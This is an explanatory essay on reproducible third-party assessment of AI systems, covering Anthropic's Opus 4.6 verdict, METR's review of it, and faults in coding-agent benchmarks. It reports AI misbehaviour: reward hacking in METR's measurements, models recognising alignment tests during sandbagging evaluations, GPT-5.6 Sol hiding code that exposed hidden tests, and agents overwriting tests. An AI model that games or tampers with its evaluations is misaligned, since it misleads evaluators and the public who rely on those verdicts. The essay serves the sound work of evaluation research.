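# Third-party reproducible assessment standards for AI systems

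## What a reproducible third-party verdict is

A reproducible third-party verdict on an AI system is a conclusion, such as "pass" or "fail", that one outside body reaches by applying a published standard and that another would also reach by applying the same standard to the same system. Reproducibility is an ordinary requirement for older products. *The Measuring Instruments (Cold-water Meters) Regulations 2006*, a set of British rules, required a water meter's results to agree closely when the user or the location changed. Any difference had to be small compared with the maximum permissible error. Nothing comparable exists for AI systems that act on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of such systems, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they behave in the real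 world.

### Who decides today

In the United States, the company that builds an AI model largely decides whether it is safe to release. The Associated Press contrasts this with cars, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research. AI companies invite private evaluators, but they can limit their access or do without them.

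OpenAI makes such decisions under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for the most serious risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group also advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets new legal requirements, but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have in-house frameworks, and much of the testing stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

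Legislators have begun to add outside checks. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices, relies on them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's AI Act obliges makers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised protocols, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that it offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. Six technology companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreeing to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones CNA lists specify who will do the audits and by when, but don't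 include a common procedure that a second auditor could follow to the same result.

### An agent that can issue refunds

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that some definitions stress tool use, more classical ones stress the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others require continued learning. They prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. An assessor needs a narrower definition, because a verdict must apply to an identifiable system. For assessment, an operational agent is an AI system that uses tools and permissions to take actions over many steps on live data or services.

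The running example is an invented customer-service agent on an online shop's website. A software vendor built it around a language model rented from an AI company. The software around the model, or harness, supplies the prompts, connects the tools, stores the conversation, retries failed steps and decides when to stop. The agent has one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds, so its mistakes can cost the shop money. Shop policy permits refunds of up to £100 to the person who placed the order, within 30 days of delivery, and everything else goes to staff.

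A verdict on this agent holds only for the system under assessment, which is one exact configuration of model version, harness, tools, permissions, safeguards and budget. If the vendor raises the refund limit to £1,000, the verdict does not cover the new configuration.

Checking only the final output of such an agent does not work well. In the Associated Press article, Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads the whole sequence of steps would find. The refund agent could likewise pay the right customer the right amount after opening two strangers' orders. It could also behave perfectly one day and not the next. El Filali and Bedar say that a single correct output "proves nothing" about such a system, and that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average performance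 is good.

### From a test to a verdict

Suppose an assessor sends 200 scripted customers to the refund agent and counts the wrongful refunds. This is an evaluation, meaning one particular test or measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, that many people use to compare systems. A benchmark score of 94% is not yet a verdict, because nobody has said what claim it supports or whether 94% is enough. The benchmark may also be faulty.

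Assessment is the wider judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction in its glossary, where an assessment may use evaluation data but also documents, interviews and a review of how the developer works. For the refund agent, an assessor might ask who at the shop reads the escalated cases, and how quickly.

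The verdict is the stated outcome on which someone will act. In this case, the shop switches the agent on or leaves it off. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses a similar term, "decision", for a conclusion that someone has or has not demonstrated that the requirements are met. This wording leaves room for a verdict of "undecided", because an assessor may lack proof both that the agent is safe and that it is dangerous.

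An assessment standard is a published document that specifies what the assessor examines, the procedure, the evidence and the decision rule. The decision rule turns evidence into a verdict, for example "pass if there are at most two wrongful refunds in 200". Someone has to choose the limit of two before the test, and testing alone cannot supply it. El Filali and Bedar assign that choice to risk assessment, which determines what harm an organisation will accept. Evaluation then measures how often the harm occurs.

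ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging it objectively against requirements set before the audit begins. An audit can examine a product or a management system. An auditor who has never run the refund agent can therefore correctly report that the vendor follows its own testing policy.

### First, second and third party

ISO/IEC sort assessors by their relation to what they assess. A vendor that tests its own refund agent performs a first-party assessment. A shop that tests the agent before buying it performs a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the result.

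Whether an assessment is first-party depends more on who controls the work than on whose name is on the report. A consultant from another firm who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work. The same will hold for the auditors whom the accord's signatories are hiring, however distinguished, if the signatories direct their work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's part seems closer to engineering help than to a third-party verdict, because its researchers will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, and their primary audience is OpenAI's own staff.

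ISO/IEC list regulators that enforce product law for consumers as examples of second parties, because they represent the users. A government laboratory that neither enforces such law nor buys the product fits the third-party definition better. This classification makes little difference to reproducibility, since a regulator can follow a published procedure as well as a private laboratory can.

The vocabulary also distinguishes a declaration, which is the first party's statement that its product meets the requirements, from certification, which is a third party's statement that it does. Buyers who see a badge on the refund agent's sales page should check which it represents.

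### Three ways to reproduce a verdict

People use "reproducing a verdict" for at least three activities, which differ in how much of the first assessor's work the outside party takes over.

| Activity | What the outside party takes over | What it makes anew |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading | The retained record of the runs and the scoring procedure | The scores and the verdict |
| Rerun | The system, the test cases and the test software | The runs, the scores and the verdict |
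| Fresh assessment | The system and the published standard | The test cases, test software, runs, scores and verdict, with its own staff |

Regrading is the way of checking a verdict that takes the least work. The first assessor of the refund agent finds one wrongful refund in 200 runs and passes the agent. A regrader takes the transcripts, tool calls and payment records from the same 200 runs, applies the scoring procedure again and counts the wrongful refunds. This reveals arithmetic errors and generous readings of doubtful cases.

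Reviewing old runs can change a result a great deal. OpenAI reports that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model earns the score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Rerunning the original scorer would presumably have given 13 hours again, because it took human judgement to find the reward hacking.

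Regrading also depends on what the first assessor kept. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might get it blocked from release. The model answered correctly, but its recorded reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples, and in none of the samples from the comparison condition. A regrader who had only the answers could not have found this. And regrading cannot expose an assessor who ran the refund agent 600 times and handed over only the best 200 runs.

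A rerun can expose an assessor who discarded runs or reported a lucky batch, and it can also reveal any step the first assessor performed without writing it down. The outside party takes the same system, scripts and test software and generates 200 new conversations. The conversations will differ because agents vary from run to run, but the verdict has to be the same. If the first run has one wrongful refund and the second has two, both pass. A second run with three would fail, so the standard needs a statistical rule for telling bad luck from a real difference. Agreement shows repeatability if the same assessor does the rerun, and reproducibility if a different one does. Neither kind of rerun can reveal a fault in the scripts or the software, because both runs use the same ones.

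In a fresh assessment, a second body works only from the standard and the system, and writes its own customer scripts and scoring software. This can expose faults in the first body's instruments. It can also expose vagueness in the standard, for instance when one body counts the 30 days from the delivery scan and the other from the invoice date. Disagreements are hard to interpret, because the agent may have varied, one set of customers may have been tougher, or the two bodies may have read a clause differently. To find where the results diverge, each body can regrade the other's record and then rerun the other's scripts. A fresh assessment cannot reveal an omission in the standard itself. If the standard never mentions customers who lie, both bodies may leave them out.

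"Reproduced" and "replicated" are easy to confuse because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped the two terms in 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the authors' own artifacts, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with artifacts it developed independently. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines artifacts as digital objects such as software, scripts and input data. An outsider's rerun of an assessment is therefore closest to "reproduced", and a fresh assessment is closest to "replicated".

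In JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology, a *repeatability condition of measurement* keeps the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place the same over a short period. A reproducibility condition involves different places, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may follow different procedures. The reproducibility entry includes advice to state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. A buyer who hears that a verdict is reproducible learns little without that statement.

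### Reproducible does not mean objective, open or correct

Objectivity concerns the assessor. ISO/IEC define impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. Two assessors can reach the same verdict without being objective, for example if both hope for future contracts from the vendor. A scrupulous assessor may also use a method that nobody else can follow, which would prevent others from reproducing the verdict.

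Transparency, or what others get to see, is separate from reproducibility. A vendor could publish every transcript and still refuse outsiders the access they need to rerun the test. Two laboratories could also use the same confidential test questions, reach the same verdict and publish almost nothing. That verdict would be reproducible, though the public would have to take the laboratories' agreement on trust.

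Validity, the distinction people miss most easily, is whether a test measures what the verdict claims. Tabassi and colleagues borrow three forms of it from older measurement sciences. Construct validity means that the measure captures the intended concept. A count of complaints is a poor measure of wrongful refunds, since customers rarely complain about being paid too much. Content validity means that the test covers the whole concept, so a test of refund decisions that includes only 200 honest customers lacks it because it does not cover fraud. Predictive validity means that the result forecasts performance in real use.

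Repeating a test gives weak protection against validity failures, because most of them are systematic. OpenAI lists known hazards, including test answers in the training data, wrong reference answers, and models that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. These usually distort the second run in the same direction as the first, so close agreement between runs can make a wrong result look more reliable than it is.

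### Three hard cases

Two bodies, both independent of the vendor, test the refund agent with their own staff and their own customers. Both use the same free checking program, which searches the agent's last message for the words "refund issued" and does not check the payment records. Both pass the agent, even though it sometimes pays a refund twice. Their verdict is reproducible but wrong, and the definition should allow for that. However, the verdict did not come from two fresh assessments, because both bodies used the same program to turn behaviour into scores. Stating which conditions changed and which did not, as JCGM recommend, would have shown this. The same problem is harder to see when assessors use a language model to grade transcripts. The grades then inherit the judging model's biases, as El Filali and Bedar warn, and two bodies that use the same judging model still share a checker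 even if they write different software around it.

Next, three experienced fraud managers read the transcripts separately. All three conclude that the shop should not switch the agent on, but none can say what decided it. Their agreement is evidence, and established practice allows for it. ISO/IEC distinguish testing, which follows a specified procedure, from inspection, which may rest on professional judgement where the requirements are general. But a fourth assessor has no procedure to follow. A standard can partly fix this by specifying how to choose the experts, what they read and how many must agree, and by requiring them to judge separately. A second panel can then check the verdict, and if it agrees, the verdict is reproducible even though nobody can explain it. But outsiders still cannot regrade the experts' reasoning, two panels that disagree cannot trace the cause, and the vendor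 does not know what to fix. Experts with the same training may also share a blind spot, which is the same problem as with the faulty checker.

In the last case, the AI company retires the model version six months after the pass, and the vendor moves the refund agent to the successor. The shop then discovers an old double payment and wants to know whether the original pass was sound. Regrading is still possible if the assessor kept the records. A rerun or a fresh assessment is possible only if the AI company archived the old model and lets an assessor use it, with a working copy of the harness and the tools. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms claims about past events or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor can still use the old record to verify that the agent made one wrongful refund in 200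 runs. Without the old model, though, no one can test whether the agent would have done as well in another 200. The successor has no verdict until someone assesses it, even though the shop's customers see the same agent under the same name.

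## Why the developer's own judgement is not enough

The case for outside assessment has four premises. First, people act on assessments of AI systems without being able to check those assessments themselves. Second, the developer gains from a favourable assessment and controls most of the evidence for it. Third, once a system is too capable for the available tests to measure, the assessment depends on someone's judgement. Fourth, a procedure that others can repeat exposes error and bias. If all four are true, people have a reason to want more than the developer's word, even if the developer is honest and competent.

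A decision Anthropic made in February 2026 is a good test case, because the company published a lot about its reasoning and an outside organisation then reviewed that reasoning. Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that can do this might speed up AI development so much that existing ways of managing its risks stop working. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 could not. If it had decided otherwise, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks, would have required it to set out the most pressing dangers from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them.

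### Who takes the verdict on trust

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The company expected the general public, major governments and other technology companies to make substantial use of Opus 4.6, but few of them could have checked that rating. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the rating depends substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey that the public knows only in summary. METR saw more than the public did, but it received only summaries of some of the conversations behind the survey.

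An ordinary buyer may not mind relying on the developer's judgement, because it can test what matters to it. A shop that rents a model for its refund agent, for example, can check whether the agent pays the right people. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations do such testing. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with pilots, for 30 to 90 minutes each. At least three researchers independently coded each interview's notes. Their 47-question online survey drew 306 valid responses, and they based their main results on the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

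Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they interviewed used no formal benchmark. These teams relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B testing, which means giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Among the deployed agents, 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. Pan and colleagues say teams went without benchmarks because few suitable ones exist and more are hard to build. One team's agent, for example, prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, a task very different from the coding and mathematics problems in traditional benchmarks.

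This can still be careful work. An A/B test is a real measurement, and 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, so somebody has a chance to catch a mistake. But the decision that an agent is good enough to use often rests on its builders' opinion, which nobody else can reproduce. The shop's customers then have to trust the shop's judgement, just as the shop has to trust the AI company's. That opinion can also go out of date quickly. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because the upgrade broke their agents.

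Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and many survey respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. The figures still show that the first premise needs narrowing. Deployers can check whether an agent does the job they use it for well, but they cannot check the developer's claims about everything else the model might do, and they seldom produce a check that their customers could use.

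### A stake in the answer

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, an internal Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, but everyone with a formal part in the decision worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

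Anthropic's stake in the result does not prove that its judgement was biased. It also has a reputation for caution to protect, and some of its choices made a favourable verdict harder to reach. For example, it used the best score achieved by any of several versions of the model saved during training.

The greater difficulty is the developer's control over the evidence, because the company being tested also sets the threshold and can change it. One trial measured how much the model helped biologists write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important sign of growing capability. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model must now help participants more before the result counts as a warning sign. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical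 failures, so the change did not affect this verdict. Anthropic says the new figure better represents the obstacles people would meet in practice, and that may well be right. But readers cannot independently check whether the change was justified or merely convenient, and the next model may score between the two figures, where the change would affect the verdict.

Anthropic's engineers also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, because they were short of time. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own results, though it considered the risk small. Outsiders know about this use of the model and the moved threshold because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

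### When the tests run out

Before testing, Anthropic set scores below which it could rule out the dangerous capability without much further argument. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. It scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just over the limit of 0.6, which the tasks' designer had set by judgement. On a second set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks, so the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate a strong system from a stronger one. The model did less well on a hard selection of real software problems, solving about 21 of 45 on average.

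When a model scores above the limit of a saturated test, a decision rule could assign a verdict of "undecided" until someone builds a harder test, rather than leave the verdict to the developer's discretion. Anthropic instead relied on its staff's impressions of the model in long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. As a precaution, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 makes the kind of safety case that the opposite verdict would have required, so that compliance with the company's rules would not rest on "difficult and subjective assessments". A mistaken verdict would therefore have done less harm. The "very low" rating in the Risk Report still depended mainly on the survey.

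The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. At first, eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" individually, and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

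The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and the tally would have been none out of 16. The tally would have been the same if they had all put the chance at 1%. That difference presumably matters to a company deciding how to protect the public.

The sample was also small. If 17% of the technical staff disagreed with the verdict, a random sample of 16 people would still include no dissenters about one time in 20. Anthropic chose the 16 deliberately rather than at random, mixing people from general research channels with people in infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. Before the follow-up conversations, five of the 16 (31%) dissented.

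The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*, called the survey a case of Anthropic "marking their own homework" and warned of groupthink and social pressure. He added that he did not expect the model to be dangerous.

### METR's review

METR (2026) published its review of the automated-research section on 8 May, about three months after the model's release. It based one version on the Risk Report as it stood and another on the assumption that certain corrections would be made, and it recommends the first. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish this.

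Two of METR's objections concern the argument itself and would apply whatever the survey had found. The first is about Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. METR thinks this is probably correct, but wants an explicit argument for it, ideally with data comparing models with human experts in several fields. The second is that danger could begin before full automation. AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only choose the direction. Progress could then accelerate enormously without any model replacing a whole researcher. METR rated both problems "significant", which in its scheme means they add real uncertainty but do not overturn the main conclusion.

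METR also rated the answer options a significant problem, since "under 50%" leaves the risk anywhere between 0 and 50%. It gave the same rating to the reliance on respondents' judgement. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and that experience makes it doubt that people estimate such effects accurately, especially when they have spent little time with a model and have to guess what it could do with better tooling.

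METR considered three further weaknesses minor. The first was the number of respondents. The second was the wording, which may have pushed people towards a reassuring answer. Anthropic put "ASL 4", its label for a stricter level of safeguards, in the survey's title and told respondents at the top that their answers would help rule that level out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The third was the follow-up conversations. Employees may feel more pressure in a direct exchange than on a form, and Anthropic approached only those whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think, from the summaries it saw, that the pressure had been strong.

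Anthropic also made a counting error. One of the five people it contacted never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and included them in "none of the participants". METR rated this error significant and wrote that an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. It also made a minor complaint that the survey specified "modest" improvements to the tooling but the Risk Report omitted the word, which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and dropped them from the second version of its review.

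METR had other grounds for agreeing with the verdict. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions, which included examples of mistakes the model makes, also helped but were not enough on their own. If METR had seen only the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed.

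### What repetition would add

The review is strong evidence for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for reproducibility. METR defined its rating scale but used its own judgement to separate "minor" from "significant", and another reviewer could reasonably call a sample of 16 a significant weakness. Anthropic also had a veto over publication, though it removed nothing.

The survey's result depends on which answers are counted. The first answers split 11 against five, while counting after the follow-ups gives 15 and one missing answer. Anthropic's published summary amounts to 16 against none. These results differ because nobody outside the company knew beforehand which answers would count. The Risk Report's section on automated research also does not give the number of dissenters that would have changed the verdict. If both points had been fixed in advance, a second person could have found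 the counting error without any special insight into AI.

Asking 16 other employees the same questions would show how much the result depended on whom Anthropic had asked. Detecting leading wording requires changing the questionnaire, for instance by giving half the respondents a neutral version. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a clearer account of how long each person had used the model. It also recommends either adding an answer such as "under 1%" or letting respondents choose their own percentage.

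The fourth premise therefore holds for bias only when the second attempt does not share that bias. Even with a better, more neutral questionnaire, some employees could lack the knowledge to answer well. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one. Employees who had not worked with that harness had little basis for estimating what three more months of tooling might bring.

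### Later verdicts

Anthropic has since relied on comparisons between models. In May, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covered automated research along with other severe risks and concluded that the model did not surpass the company's most capable one. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise began from the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

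Comparing a new model with an older one is easier to repeat than a staff survey, because an outsider with access to both models can give them the same tasks. But the verdict on the new model then depends on the verdict on the older one, so if Anthropic misjudged the older model, a finding that the new one is no more capable will carry over the error. The comparison also can't rely on saturated tests, because both models would score near the maximum even if one were more capable.

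In its August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised on the investor site Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research to "low", from "very low" in February. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*.

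### In the developer's defence

A developer knows its system best, but it can give that knowledge to an outside assessor as evidence without also making the ruling. The vendor of the refund agent, for example, can explain its payment software. An assessor who ignored such knowledge would do worse work. Anthropic could examine versions of Opus 4.6 from throughout its training, including some without safeguards, and its staff had used the model in their daily work. METR needed Anthropic's private documents to review the verdict at all. But knowing a system well doesn't guarantee a good forecast of what it will do with better tools, which is what Anthropic asked its employees for.

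Their judgement can also be right, and METR thought it was in this case, but the better evidence arrived only after the model was in use. People who used Opus 4.6 in February could not know that months of public use would pass without credible reports of automated science. If the model had been dangerous, the evidence from those months would have been actual harm. A correct verdict reached on weak grounds also doesn't assure anyone that the next one will be correct, and METR expressly limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models.

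Outside review takes time, as developers can fairly point out. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April, more than seven weeks later, for a section of about five pages. The system card for Opus 4.8 came out 20 days after METR published. A published procedure might shorten the work, since the two sides would not have to agree each time on what counts as evidence, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

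A developer can also rule against itself, for example by shelving a finished model that did badly in its own safety tests. That decision is easy to believe because the company gives up revenue. Outsiders have more reason to ask for proof when the developer releases a model, since it earns revenue by doing so. The shelving would therefore support trust in the developer's refusals, but it would be much weaker evidence about the models it has cleared. To judge those, an outsider would want to know what result counts as a failure and whether the developer held earlier models to the same standard.

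From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models helping with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, in a report that also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. But in its February Risk Report, the company had listed those filters among its protections while they were still off on those platforms. An outside assessor with access to the traffic might have found the gap sooner. METR could not have, because its review did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

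The hardest objection is that some rare risks may allow no repeatable test. If the refund agent pays the wrong person once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 200 conversations will miss it 98% of the time, but the shop can run a longer test. Nobody can automate thousands of research laboratories to count how many cause a catastrophe. For a risk like that, an assessor has to test something else, such as a capability the harm requires, and infer the risk from the result. Anthropic did this when it ruled out full automation and inferred that the risk was low. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 lacked the capability, but recorded its position as "uncertain" on whether this was enough to call the risk low. Two assessors could get identical results from the capability test and still disagree about that inference.

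## Where benchmark scores fall short as verdicts on agents

Unlike Anthropic's staff survey, a benchmark is easy for others to repeat. The tasks are the same for everybody, software usually does the scoring, and anyone with access to the model and the test files can run it again. But a rerun also repeats any flaws in the tasks and scoring. In 2026, audits of two of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents found many flaws in both.

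### The same wrong grade in every laboratory

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that developers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the problem is gone and whether everything else still works. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

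Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI conceded that faults remained. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

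At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task's tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the task's tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

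The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model kept failing and which were therefore more likely to be faulty. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If they are as close to impossible as OpenAI believes, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to tell the leading models apart.

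OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

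Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lax, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most about 70 percentage points from the sound ones. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed many broken tasks, either because the tests were lax or because it supplied a detail that the instructions had left out.

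The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit separate from the federal CAISI, had meanwhile adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it tests all models with the same setup. This outside repetition is useful because it removes differences in how companies run their own tests. But a correct fix that fails an unfair test at OpenAI will also fail it at CAIS and every other laboratory. People found the faults by reading the tasks, and even then the two reviews differed by 49 tasks.

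### What has to hold between capability and score

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that must hold before a benchmark score supports a claim about what an agent can do. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that the scoring software reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The tests that require "get_annotation" lack outcome validity because they report failure for a working fix.

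Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks, chosen partly for their popularity. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The proportions may differ for lesser-known benchmarks, which have presumably had less scrutiny.

The benchmark closest to the refund agent is τ-bench, in which simulated customers of an airline and a shop make requests of an agent. In 38% of the airline tasks, the request is deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent should refuse it. The scoring software counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

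The example rule for the refund agent, "pass if there are at most two wrongful refunds in 200", has the same fault. An agent that never answers a customer pays no wrongful refunds and passes. A better rule would also require the agent to pay most of the refunds customers are owed.

| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
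| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 percentage points |
| WebArena, use of websites | The scoring ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Success overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
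| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's success understated by 28 percentage points |

These errors differ in kind. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could score by doing nothing or by replacing the tests, but they don't prove that any commercial model earned its score that way. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real agents. OSWorld also shows that a benchmark can become less reliable over time, since an identical agent could score lower a year later because a website had been redesigned.

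Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break into vulnerable web applications. One kind of attack works by making a database pause. The scoring software searched the database's log for the pause command without checking that the database had executed it, which overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. This is the same mistake as searching the refund agent's last message for the words "refund issued". Agents also succeeded suspiciously often at another attack, because they could reach the target server directly without attacking anything. Closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

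### When the agent cheats

A fixed set of tasks can still produce very different results if the assessor has not decided how to score runs in which the agent breaks the rules. METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of what AI agents can do, has this problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

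METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

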